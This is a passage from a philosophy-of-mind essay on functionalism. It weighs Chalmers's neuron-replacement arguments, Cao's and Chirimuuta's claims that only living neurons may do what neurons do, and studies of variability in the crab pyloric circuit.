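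Neither objector shows that Robot lacks experiences. Schwitzgebel even argues, on other grounds, that beings made of other materials probably have experiences (*Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, 2025). But if either objection succeeds, the replacement argument does not show that material is irrelevant once behaviour is fixed.

### How much detail fixes behaviour?

Even if the replacement argument were sound, the criterion would have a separate problem. By this criterion, the two-state table alone describes the drinks machine in enough detail, unless the speed of delivery counts as behaviour.

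For a brain, several quite different descriptions would also fix behaviour.

| Description of the brain | Does it fix behaviour? | Something else that could fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hemispheres with a few states each | No | Almost any pair of linked parts |
| One component with an enormous number of states | Yes | Any system with the same dispositions |
| Ten large regions, each with an enormous number of states | Yes | Ten devices that affect one another as the regions do |
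| Every neuron | Probably | A silicon network, or a crowd with one person per neuron |

Chalmers's definition of an organization allows for a single component. Any system with the right dispositions will fit the one-component description, however it works inside, because we can always group its states by what the system would go on to do, as with the look-up drinks machine. If the principle applied at that level of detail, it would amount to a form of behaviourism, and even Blockhead would qualify if one could be built.

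Chalmers's principle covers more systems at a coarser grain, so it is fairly cautious if "fine enough" means the level of neurons and very bold if it means any level that fixes behaviour. His wording allows the bold reading, but nearly all his examples are about neurons.

The replacement argument narrows the choice of detail somewhat. It needs parts small enough to swap a few at a time, and Chalmers concedes that switching half a brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He thinks pieces of up to a fifth or a quarter might be acceptable. But a tenth of a brain contains about ten billion neurons. A device could reproduce that tenth's effects on everything else without containing anything like a neuron, and the person would still notice nothing when someone flipped the switch. So if the dancing qualia argument works at all, it works for ten large regions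 as well as for neurons. The fading qualia argument supports small parts more strongly, since it is less absurd for experience to vanish when a tenth of the brain changes at once than when a few neurons do.

Chalmers's later formulation, from 2010, might help. According to *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, it requires a grain that fixes the mechanisms producing behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This would exclude the single component and probably the ten devices. But mechanisms can also be described in more or less detail. The mechanism by which someone answers a question includes firing neurons, and the mechanism by which a neuron fires includes channels and ions, so a functionalist would need a further reason to stop at the neurons.

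It is also unclear how closely behaviour has to match. Someone might press a button 250 milliseconds after a light comes on, and 270 milliseconds after it on the next trial. A silicon duplicate that was a millisecond slower on average would surely count as behaving the same way. If exact times mattered, the description might have to include whatever molecular events can slightly delay a nerve impulse, which would lead back towards physics. One sensible standard is that a duplicate may differ from a person about as much as the person differs from one occasion to the next. But that is a decision about what to count as behaviour, and it needs its own justification if experience is supposed to depend on it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about tests of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. These tests vary in length, judges and pass mark, and he sees no reason to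 think any one setting is right for detecting consciousness.

Chalmers allows much larger differences in speed. A system with the right organization might run far faster or slower than the original, in which case one couldn't simply plug part of it into a living brain. He would run the experiment on a version adjusted to the right speed, and he admits that this leaves open whether speed itself affects experience. So he doesn't treat speed as part of the organization. Yet a person whose brain ran a thousand times slower could not catch a ball, which is clearly a behavioural capacity. To include slow systems such as the crowd, he has to describe dispositions by which events follow which, without specifying how soon.

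Noise raises a related difficulty. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, supposes that brain processes are partly random. A group of neurons and its silicon copy would then drift into different states, and switching between them could produce a sequence of signals that neither would produce alone. The person might notice something odd. This is a weaker objection to Chalmers than it seems, because the person would be noticing a mismatch in the signals, which could occur even if the two circuits produced the same kind of experience. But it shows that in a noisy brain, "the same dispositions" can only mean the same probabilities of behaving in various ways.

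### Why behaviour might settle experience

A precise match in behaviour is a fact about what a system does, so Chalmers needs a reason to think that it bears on what the system feels. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues from how researchers study consciousness. Because they have no "experience meter", they identify the brain processes behind an experience by finding out which information a subject can report or use to control action. They could therefore never find evidence that a process with no connection to report or control is the basis of experience.

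Chalmers then considers whether experience might require something besides the right functioning. For example, it could require being Australian, or being within a hundred million miles of a star. Both requirements fit everything he knows from his own case, but they are absurdly arbitrary. He regards a biological requirement as equally arbitrary.

The comparison with nationality understates the case for biology a little, since every creature we confidently regard as conscious is alive and has nerve cells. But those creatures also share a good deal of functional organization. Drugs and injuries that alter experience change both the brain's chemistry and what the brain does, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The lack of an experience meter also limits what anyone could find out, but it doesn't follow that experience can depend only on things that affect behaviour.

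Chalmers's dislike of arbitrary extras may even count against the neural level. If experience accompanies the availability of information for report and control, a law that also required a particular arrangement of neurons would add an unexplained condition, so a coarser description would be preferable. Lamme's theory favours a finer one, because it implies that local activity can matter to experience without affecting what anyone reports. A description just fine enough to fix behaviour might omit that activity, but a neuron-level description would include it. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory could therefore agree with Chalmers that the neural level is the right one, but not with his reason for choosing it.

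### What if only neurons can do it?

Chalmers considers the objection that no chip could do everything a neuron does. He replies that in that case no silicon system would have the organization of a brain, but the principle would be unaffected, because it concerns only systems that do have that organization. The principle is that if a system has the same organization as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. Mogensen (2024), in an earlier version of *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers thereby concedes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have that organization.

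In the notation used earlier, Chalmers's principle implies that every system in the class [b]g has the same experience as the brain b, where g is a grain that fixes behaviour. It doesn't imply that the class contains anything but brains, so it doesn't prevent a collapse in extension. An identity theorist could accept the principle and add that it applies only to brains.

Chalmers's principle is that organization guarantees experience by a law of nature, not that the two are identical. He calls this view *nonreductive functionalism* because it is compatible with experience being something over and above the physical. Most functionalists make the stronger claim that filling the role is what *makes* a state pain.

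Schwitzgebel's argument about aliens would support minds without brains even if no duplicate of a brain were possible. He argues that if many species in the universe build cities, use language and plan for the long term, it would be suspiciously lucky if only the ones with biology like ours were conscious. Such aliens need not share our neuron-by-neuron organization. But the argument doesn't identify what their minds would have in common with ours, so it doesn't settle the level of detail at which a functionalist should stop. A functionalist who stops at neurons still has to show that something else could do a neuron's job.

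## The living neuron: whether only biology can do what neurons do

In his replacement argument, Chalmers stipulates that a silicon chip does everything the neuron it replaces did. Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), doubts that the laws of nature allow such a chip. She accepts functionalism, and her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organization brings the same experience. But she disputes Putnam's confidence that physically different things can have the same organization.

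Cao starts from the fact that a function limits what can perform it, and each added function limits it further. Many objects can hold a door open, but far fewer can also keep out the rain and let in the cat. Philosophers who defended multiple realizability usually imagined parts with a single purpose, and they pictured neurons as switches that either fire or stay silent. According to Cao, neuroscientists have since found that brain cells do many other things that matter to how the brain works. Signalling evolved from chemistry that cells already used to stay alive, so a single molecule may be a fuel, a waste product and a message. A substitute has to reproduce all these effects together, and Cao thinks very few materials could, perhaps only living tissue.

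Dopamine illustrates the problem. It helps control movement, and people with Parkinson's disease have too little of it. It is also involved in learning from rewards, cognitive control and regulating blood flow in the cortex. When doctors replace the missing dopamine to help patients move, some patients develop a gambling disorder.

### Replacing one neuron

Suppose engineers want to replace a single neuron in a living brain and leave the rest unchanged. Their first part matches only the neuron's *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses it sends along its fibre. Engineers can already build something like this. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Mahowald and Douglas presented a circuit in 1991 that responds to an input current with the same spiking pattern as a neuron from the cortex. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes later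 chips that recreate *ion channels*, the passages through which charged particles enter and leave a cell. They mimic neurons from the hippocampus and the breathing circuits of rats.

But a spiking neuron mostly affects other neurons by releasing chemical transmitters at synapses, so the part needs a supply of transmitters and a way to detect those released by other cells. It also needs more than one output, because a single *dendrite*, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce a small spike of its own and release transmitter nearby, with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. A chip that releases transmitter only when the whole cell would have fired omits these local releases.

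Engineers have begun to reproduce the chemical signalling of neurons. In 2020, Keene and colleagues joined an organic electronic device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the artificial connection. The device responds to only one neurotransmitter and does little else that a neuron does.

Nitric oxide is a small gas molecule that passes through cell membranes, so a neuron that makes it can influence nearby cells without a synapse. Cao cites experiments by Steinert and colleagues in which nitric oxide regulated how easily its target neurons fired, and work by Garthwaite and colleagues on nitric oxide signals that pass from blood vessels to nerve fibres. The engineers' part now has to make the gas in amounts that depend on its recent activity and respond to gas from elsewhere. It also has to let the gas through, because a sealed chip would shield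 the cells behind it and the original neuron did not.

**Glial cells** outside a synapse help determine how it behaves. Perea and Araque found that astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, can increase transmitter release at single synapses in the hippocampus. Ma and colleagues found that astrocytes help control the startle response in fruit flies. The replacement part must therefore emit whatever the neighbouring astrocytes respond to, and change its own behaviour when they release transmitters or growth factors. Chalmers allows for chips to replace glia too, but a chip that replaced an astrocyte would have to respond to what neurons emit and release the substances that neurons respond to.

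The next difficulty is that a neuron's fuel also carries signals. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called **ATP**, but neurons also have receptors for it, and astrocytes release it as a signal that weakens some synapses. One product of ATP's breakdown is **adenosine**, which has its own receptors and generally makes neurons less active. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking these receptors. A battery-powered part would need neither molecule as fuel, but it would have to release both at rates that reflected how hard the missing neuron would have been working. The engineers also can't substitute a similar molecule. Neurons respond to guanosine, a chemical relative of adenosine, but Cao notes that its effects are only partly the same.

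Active neurons also draw more blood to their region of the brain. In 2008, Moore and Cao proposed that changes in blood flow also help determine how neurons process information. If they are right, a replacement for a neuron must both send the signals that widen blood vessels and respond to the resulting changes in blood flow.

The way a neuron changes itself may be the hardest thing to copy. It gains and loses synapses, makes new receptors and adjusts its sensitivity to keep its activity within limits. Cao counts these internal changes as outputs because they alter how the cell will respond later. A replacement that left them out might match the neuron for a few hundred milliseconds, then differ from it more with every day of learning. To continue matching the neuron, it would have to grow new connections in places its designers could not have specified in advance.

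By this stage the part is no longer much like a chip. It exchanges the same molecules as a neuron, lets the same gases through, behaves as if it burned the same fuel, and grows. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta wrote in 2024 that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would be "something more like a duplicate". *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes this remark against Chalmers.

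### When the neighbours are silicon too

Most of these requirements come from the living cells around the part. Those cells need real nitric oxide, but in Chalmers's series they are later replaced by chips too, and an electronic signal could then replace the gas. Since his definition of an organization leaves out what the components are made of, a network of chips that followed the right rules would have the organization of a brain without any of its chemistry.

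Cao replies that the chips would have to calculate what the chemistry does. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. She argues that if a simulation is less efficient than the original by enough orders of magnitude, it may be physically impossible to run in the time and space available.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta calls what a system does *practically medium independent* if people could feasibly implement some formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and that description is rich enough to account for all the system's known abilities. She thinks no description of the brain is likely to meet both conditions. Artificial neural networks run on silicon but omit chemical signalling, while a description that included the molecules might be rich enough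 but would take too many resources to run. She allows that digital machines may have an alien kind of intelligence, but claims they could not feasibly get a human kind by reproducing the workings of a brain.

Chirimuuta also gives a reason to expect brains to depend on their material. Suppose someone sends signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If an observer can distinguish sixteen angles, each position of the same arm carries four bits (2⁴ = 16). But this richer code is harder to transfer to a lamp that is either on or off, because it depends on a limb that can turn through those angles. Brains evolved under strict limits on energy, and she infers that they exploit whatever useful properties their cells have. The human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster may use two megawatts, over 100,000 times as much.

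This explains well why a copy of a brain would be wasteful, but such a copy might still work. The collapse argument requires the stronger conclusion that the laws of nature rule the copy out. Chirimuuta says that a computation's demands for time, energy and space amount to impossibility only when they reach a cosmic scale, and she leaves it to future work to estimate whether simulating a circuit's chemistry would demand that much.

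The argument is stronger if speed is part of the function, as Cao believes. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter. Opposite sides of a computer that size could therefore exchange at most five signals, one after another, in the quarter of a second a person needs to press a button when a light comes on. Such a computer could not behave like a person however much energy it had. But Chalmers doesn't treat speed as part of the organization, so he could accept a gigantic machine that thought very slowly.

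The amount of computation needed also depends on how closely the simulation has to follow the molecules. Recording only how much nitric oxide reaches a cell and how far this changes the cell's sensitivity takes much less computation. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled how much molecular detail they can leave out. She cites Arkhipov and colleagues, whose extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

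### The same minds for different reasons

If only living neurons can do what neurons do, then functionalists who describe the mind at the level of neurons attribute minds only to brains, so their theory collapses into the identity theory in extension. This could happen even if the third premise of the collapse argument, that no intermediate grain is a stopping point, were false. A functionalist might have an excellent reason to stop at what brain cells do for one another, even if only brains can do it.

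Cao denies that the two theories would then be the same. She says a functionalist, a behaviourist and an identity theorist might all agree about which actual systems have minds, but for different reasons. In one of her examples, the brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functional properties, yet probably no set of materials that together look green could do everything a brain does. Nobody would conclude from this that not being green is part of what it is to think. The example is imperfect, since plenty of mindless things are not green either, whereas the brain property would belong only to things with minds. But it shows that a physical feature can be unavoidable in anything that fills a role, even though the feature is not part of the role.

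The two theories would also give different explanations of why a system lacks a mind. Identity theorists would say that a silicon system feels no pain because it lacks the right kind of brain state. Cao would say that it feels none because it can't do something that brain cells do, and she could specify what. If the laws of nature were different and silicon could do it, she would have no further reason to deny the system pain. Block would still have a reason, because he thinks biology contributes something besides its function. Pelczar draws attention to this difference between them.

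This position is a collapse in nature only if properties that always occur together under the actual laws are the same property, as the collapse argument's seventh premise implies. Cao offers no support for that premise.

It may seem odd to call a theory functionalist if it allows minds only to things with brains. Philosophers used multiple realization to argue against the identity theory and, as Polger and Shapiro explain in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, to justify treating psychology as an autonomous science. Functionalism without multiple realizability can't support either argument. Cao replies that psychology's autonomy is partly an empirical question, so a theory that guarantees it a priori is defective. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), also holds that a functionalist can reject the familiar claims about multiple realizability.

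They are right about the name. Even if only one alloy could survive inside a carburettor, its job would still be what made it a carburettor. Functionalism is a claim about what makes a state mental, and we need further facts to establish how many kinds of thing can be in that state.

But a functionalist who agrees with Cao must give up the first premise of Putnam's argument against the identity theory, and must deny minds to aliens with a different chemistry as well as to robots. Cao herself calls the view a "chauvinistic functionalism". It does deal with liberalism, since she can say that Blockhead lacks a mind because nothing built like that could have the right functional organization. The same reasoning would exclude a crowd with radios, but only because it would exclude nearly everything.

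### Upkeep, or part of the mind?

The essay *Questioning computationalism* asks what would happen if someone with artificial neurons fell ill. The neurons might not respond to medical care as cells do, and an MRI scanner might interfere with them. These would be real differences in what the parts do, but few people would say that being safe in a scanner is part of what pain is. Critics of Cao can make a similar point about much of the brain's chemistry, which may only keep the cells alive and working, just as a fan keeps a computer running but is not part of its program.

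Chirimuuta uses the fan to argue the opposite. Engineers spend money and energy to keep a computer's temperature from affecting its calculations, so that a user can ignore everything about the machine except the program. There was no selective pressure for a similar separation in the brain. In her blog post *The Details Might Just Matter*, she concludes that nobody can draw a clean line between the cognitive and non-cognitive properties of brain tissue.

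Some cells that scientists once regarded as mere support do more than that. Cao cites a paper by Han and colleagues, who put human glial progenitor cells, which develop into glia, into the forebrains of mice. The mice learned better as adults. This is also a successful replacement of a kind, because cells from one species functioned in the brain of another, though they were still living glial cells.

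But one molecule can do two separate jobs. ATP is fuel when it powers a pump in a cell's membrane, and a signal when it attaches to a neighbour's receptor. A part that ran on a battery could release ATP only as a signal. It would have to calculate how much fuel a neuron would have used, which makes it harder to build, but it could send the right signal without burning that fuel. So the fact that ATP evolved to do both jobs doesn't show that upkeep is part of the mental role.

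Recent work on the brain's energy supply leaves open whether only biology can do what neurons do. LMU's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025) reports a study in which David Colaço and Philipp Haueis argue that theories of memory, perception and attention should take metabolic limits into account. The brain makes up about two per cent of the body's mass but consumes around a fifth of its energy, and models of cognition rarely include this. But a model could include a limit on energy use, and an electrical machine could operate within the same limit.

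Another defence of Cao's position relies on the number of mechanisms. In the online discussion *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, one side concedes that the evidence for each mechanism is weak but argues that at least one of them probably matters. Suppose there are twenty, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of mattering to the mind. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The other side answers that, for the argument to work, a mechanism that matters must also be very computationally demanding to simulate. If each one that matters has a 10 per cent chance of being too demanding for any machine to reproduce, the chance that at least one meets both conditions is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on the second condition.

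The same discussion suggests that a simulation is accurate enough if it differs from the original person no more than that person differs from their usual self when very short of sleep. Adenosine levels rise during long periods awake, so this standard would tolerate some errors in the simulated chemistry. Chalmers similarly holds that a duplicate need only respond in ways that the original, noisy brain might have. Godfrey-Smith has replied that this works for a single operation, but that neurons change as they operate, so small differences compound over time. This doesn't entirely answer Chalmers. Two runs of the same noisy brain from the same starting point would also diverge, so the duplicate fails only if it diverges in ways that the brain never would.

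### Several parts, looser matches and stable patterns

Functionalism doesn't require replacing one cell with one part, as the engineers were trying to do. One device could handle the spikes, a second the nitric oxide and a third the adenosine, and together they might do what the neuron did. The parts could also make up for one another's differences, as a thin wire made of a good conductor can have the same resistance as a thicker one made of a poor conductor. Cao notes that Aizawa and Gillett think such compensating adjustments are enough for multiple realizability.

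A group of devices still has to fit into the neuron's space and avoid side effects, such as heat that alters nearby cells. But the argument so far does not show that the group would have to be alive. It shows at most that a substitute among living cells must handle the same molecules they do. A non-living device that released real nitric oxide would be a new realizer, and very different from the digital chip that Chalmers imagined.

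One could instead relax the requirement that the two systems have the same organization. In *The Metaphysics of Mind and the Multiple Sources of Multiple Realizability*, Maley and Piccinini (2012) say that two systems with the same property realize it differently if the explanations of how they have it involve different components, a different organization of them, or both. In an online discussion of their draft, Aizawa objected that this could count the neurons and the biochemistry behind a single pain as two realizations of it. Piccinini was inclined to add that the explanations must be at the same level.

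On this definition, a machine could share a mental state with a person without copying what the neurons do. Cao says she is arguing only against the traditional version of multiple realizability. She is even optimistic about machines that reproduce narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because few of the brain's functions matter for those abilities. But the looser definition doesn't specify which property the person and the machine must share. If it is only the ability to respond as a person would, Blockhead has it too. Functionalists can use the definition to defend silicon minds only if they already have a reason to describe mental states more coarsely than Cao does.

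Such a reason might come from the way living cells change. In a 2018 passage quoted by Cao, Chirimuuta says that living, metabolizing cells can be crucial to what the nervous system does even if its functions are multiply realized. The brain's material is always changing, yet an animal keeps the same abilities. Chirimuuta compares the patterns that sustain these abilities to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. Descriptions of single cells or small circuits are too fine to reveal these patterns, so she calls for descriptions at a middle, or "meso", level. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful, but the two may disagree about whether any of them is multiply realizable.

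If there are such patterns, an artificial part would not have to match everything about the neuron it replaced, because the neuron itself will change. Measurements of how well a small circuit in the crab's stomach tolerates differences among its cells give some idea of how much could vary. But Chirimuuta describes variation only among living cells. The pattern could survive any amount of that variation and still be one that only living cells can sustain.

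## The crab's stomach circuit: different cells, the same rhythm

Cao argues that only living neurons can do what neurons do, but this leaves open how closely one living neuron has to match another. A small circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters is good for studying this question because biologists know what it does, which cells belong to it and how those cells connect. They know far less about the circuits behind human pain.

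### A rhythm in three parts

The circuit drives the pylorus, the part of the stomach that leads to the hindgut. The muscles there have to contract in order, so the neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed sequence that repeats about every second and a half in a lobster.

One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons form the pacemaker. They are electrically connected and burst together without needing input from the other cells. The rest of the circuit is a single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons. All the chemical synapses are inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences the LP and PY neurons while it fires. When it stops, they rebound and fire bursts. The LP neuron fires first, partly because its inhibition comes mainly through fast synapses whose effect wears off quickly, while the PY neurons receive more slow inhibition. The order is therefore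 PD, LP, PY, and then PD again.

How a neuron fires depends on its ion channels. The *conductance* of one kind of channel measures how easily current flows through all the channels of that kind in the cell, so a cell with more of them has a higher conductance. Biologists also measure the strength of a synapse as a conductance, and they give both in nanosiemens (nS).

### Twenty million stomachs

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to set these conductances. Their computer model had three cells, one for the whole pacemaker, one for the LP neuron and one for all the PY neurons. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell, each with its own mix of eight membrane conductances. Seven synapses joined the cells. Four of these could take any of five strengths between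 0 and 100 nS, and the three that led to the PY cell could take any of six. The number of possible circuits was

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and they simulated every one, which took several months. They then applied two tests. The first required the cells to burst in the right order in every cycle. The second also required fifteen features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts, to fall within the normal range in recordings from 99 lobsters.

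| | Circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Right order and all fifteen features | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test, so the settings matter. But the successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range, including zero. The exception was the synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell, which was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance that Prinz and her colleagues compared differed at least threefold.

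Bechtel and Mundale might object that the rhythm is described loosely and the cells exactly. Prinz and her colleagues had in effect checked for this. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from the successful ones, and for each they collected the circuits that came within 10 per cent of it on all fifteen features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most of the synapses still varied over their whole range.

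The model omits two types of neuron and treats each cell as a single compartment. Prinz and colleagues call it semi-realistic, and add that fewer circuits might pass if each also had to work under the chemicals that modulate the rhythm in a living animal. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, questions whether a database of models can settle the matter and whether real circuits vary so much.

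### Measurements in real crabs

Real circuits vary a good deal, though less than the models. Every crab has one LP neuron, so biologists can compare the same cell across animals. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, found two- to fourfold differences between crabs in three of its potassium currents. When they compared channel messenger RNA in the two PD neurons of a single crab, the levels were similar, so measurement error probably explains little of the variation between crabs.

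Goaillard et al. (2009) recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs and measured some of the cells' properties in smaller groups of them. The cycle lasted between 0.53 and 1.44 seconds, but each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. The current that a signalling peptide switches on in the LP neuron varied almost sixfold between crabs.

They also separated the inhibition that the LP neuron receives from AB and from PD, in 22 crabs.

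| Maximum conductance of the input to LP | Mean (nS) | Standard deviation (nS) |
|---|---|---|
| From AB | 97 | 32 |
| From PD | 57 | 23 |
| Total | 154 | 29 |

If the two inputs had varied independently, the standard deviation of the total would have been √(32² + 23²), or about 39. It was only 29, because crabs with a strong input from AB tended to have a weak one from PD. The rhythm still differed between crabs. The synapse from PD is the slower of the two, and the LP neuron fired later in the cycle in crabs where that synapse was strong. Goaillard et al. also warn that such correlations could be by-products of how cells make their channels, and that the rhythm may not need them.

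The settings also change within one animal, because neurons constantly replace their ion channels. Stolting and Beer write in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) that a circuit cut off from the rest of the nervous system's input falls silent, then recovers its rhythm over several days, often with different conductances.

This recovery is puzzling because each neuron seems to regulate only its own average activity, which would be the same if the cells fired in the wrong order. Stolting and Beer built model circuits that regulated themselves this way. Some always recovered the right order after a disturbance, and others could not. Regulation succeeded when every setting the circuit could reach that produced the target activity levels also produced the right order.

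### Ignoring what varies

Marder concluded in a 2018 lecture, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, that each animal at each moment has found its own way to produce "good enough" movements. This suggests where functionalists could stop adding detail. They could ignore any difference that occurs between normal individuals, or within one individual over time, and that leaves the function unchanged.

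The rule blocks a collapse into exact cellular states. A description of every conductance in one lobster's circuit would not fit another lobster, or perhaps even the same lobster a month later, although the rhythm is present in each case. If pain were an exact cellular state, two people could hardly ever share it, and one person might never have the same pain twice. According to the collapse argument's third premise, any reason for adding one layer of detail is equally a reason for adding the next. But we mention synapses because some of their settings destroy the rhythm, which gives us no reason to distinguish between two combinations of settings that both produce it.

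A functionalist can ignore which working combination of conductances a circuit has, but not each conductance taken separately. A synapse can have almost any strength if the other conductances suit it, but changing that strength alone may stop the rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found in models that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own channels.

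*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) scores a version of the circuit with twenty channel settings by how close its rhythm comes to a target. Near a peak in this score, moving the settings a distance d in a given direction lowers the score by about ½λd², where λ measures how sharply the score curves in that direction. The values of λ were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. If λ is 10,000 times smaller in one direction than in another, the settings can move 100 times further that way for the same loss. The rhythm therefore tolerates much larger changes in some combinations of channel settings than in others.

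Identity theorists also have to choose a grain, and they can adopt the same rule. They would then identify the rhythm with a broad type of cellular state that covers all the workable combinations. The two theories could still agree, at this coarser grain, about which systems qualify. But the workable combinations are scattered widely among the unworkable ones, and the obvious thing the workable ones share is the rhythm they produce. An identity theorist who groups them for that reason is relying on their function.

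### Do compensating differences count?

Aizawa argues that when a change in one property offsets a change in another, the result has more than one realization. The speed of a nerve impulse, for example, depends on the diameter of the fibre, the resistance and capacitance of its membrane, and the resistance of the fluid inside. Different combinations of these can give exactly the same speed. In some ageing eyes, gradual changes in the curvature of the lens may offset changes in how strongly its interior bends light, so that the person's vision stays sharp. Sharp vision would then have two realizations in one individual.

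Such examples are harder to dismiss as mismatches of grain than the octopus's hunger was, because if two nerve fibres conduct at exactly the same speed, a more precise description of that speed will not distinguish them.

Other philosophers reply that the realizers are not different enough. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says that two watches do not realize timekeeping in different ways just because one has a slightly longer hand, since that difference isn't relevant enough. The post admits that it is hard to specify which differences are relevant, but it argues that anyone who uses multiple realization against the identity theory must do so.

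The watch hand is a poor match for the crab because a longer hand doesn't need anything to offset it, whereas a stronger synapse may ruin the rhythm unless something else changes too. Goaillard et al. distinguish conductances that vary because their exact values do not matter from those that vary because other conductances vary along with them. Only the first kind resembles the length of the hand.

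Shapiro's two spring-driven watches are a closer comparison, because the length of a spring does affect timekeeping. Two crabs likewise have the same kinds of channel and synapse in different amounts, and it seems reasonable to say their circuits work the same way. The reply is weaker for model circuits that lack a synapse others have.

The right level of detail for a functional description doesn't depend on whether two crabs have two realizations of the rhythm or two versions of one realization. Either way, each crab can produce the rhythm without the other's exact conductances, so a description that required them would be too detailed.

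### What every crab has in common

All these variants are made of neurons. Variation among them can show that a detail is unnecessary, but a detail they all share may be unnecessary too. Lobsters' PD neurons all release acetylcholine, perhaps because the circuit needs it, or perhaps only because lobsters inherited it from a common ancestor. The rule therefore limits how fine a functional description should be, but it doesn't settle whether the description should include the features that all normal individuals share. Cao could accept everything in the crab studies and still deny that silicon could do what neurons do.

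The twenty million circuits were computer models of neurons, and they show that the equations for neurons have many solutions. Stolting and Beer's model is more abstract. Each of its three units has no ion channels, only a level of activity that depends on the other units and on itself. The starts and ends of the three bursts can occur in 120 orders. Stolting and Beer count ten of these as versions of the crab's rhythm, and their networks produced eight of the ten. These networks have the circuit's function if that function is only to produce the order of the bursts, but not if it is to move food through a stomach, which would require a machine that acts on real muscles.

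Biologists can at least settle that question by looking at what the stomach does. People's brains vary too. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* notes that the standard map of the motor cortex is an average over individuals who differ substantially. But people also differ in how much a given injury hurts, and nobody can yet say which differences between brains leave the pain the same. A functionalist first needs some account of what the function is to apply the rule to minds.

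### Alike in cool water, different in hot

Another difficulty for the rule is that two circuits may match under some conditions and not under others. The Atlantic crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water between about 3 and 24 °C. As its circuit warms, the rhythm speeds up, but *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that the relative timing of the bursts hardly changes between 7 and 23 °C. At higher temperatures the rhythm eventually breaks down, or "crashes". *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes circuits that had behaved alike but crashed in different ways. For *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (2013), Rinberg, Taylor and Marder isolated the pacemaker with drugs and heated it. Above 23 °C, some pacemakers sped up, some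 slowed down and many stopped.

Acidity has a similar effect. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) bathed fifteen of these circuits in solutions ranging from acidic to strongly alkaline. The rhythm generally held up between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. At pH 10.4, one circuit kept a strong rhythm while another's was slow and weak. Haley and her colleagues think hidden differences in conductance are almost certainly responsible, though they did not measure conductances in these circuits.

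A functional role includes what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, such as those in the unused squares of the drinks machine's table. If the stomach circuit's role covers boiling and freezing as well as ordinary seawater, two crabs' circuits do not have the same organization after all. The wider the range of conditions, the fewer systems match, and if every possible condition counts, probably only near-duplicates will. The rule would then fail to prevent the collapse.

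The obvious remedy is to count only the conditions in which the animal normally lives, and this works fairly well for temperature alone, since the circuits behave alike over most of the range that crabs experience. But crabs near the shore may meet warm water and unusual pH together. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, found that at 23 °C the rhythm faltered in two of eight circuits in acid and two of six in alkali, but in none of fifteen in ordinary saline.

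The temperatures an animal can tolerate also change with experience. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, Marder and colleagues tested crabs whose circuits had a normal rhythm at low temperatures but did not crash until 36 or 37 °C, higher than in any previous year. Under the rule, whatever had changed in those circuits is irrelevant if we count only how they behave in cool water, but relevant if we also count how they behave in hot water.

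The same choice arises for pain. Two people's brains might respond alike to a burn and differently to an anaesthetic. Whether they were in the same functional state before the anaesthetic depends on whether the role of pain includes how it responds to drugs, and we cannot settle that by observing how brains naturally vary.

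## The simulated brain: looking for a level whose workings can be described on their own

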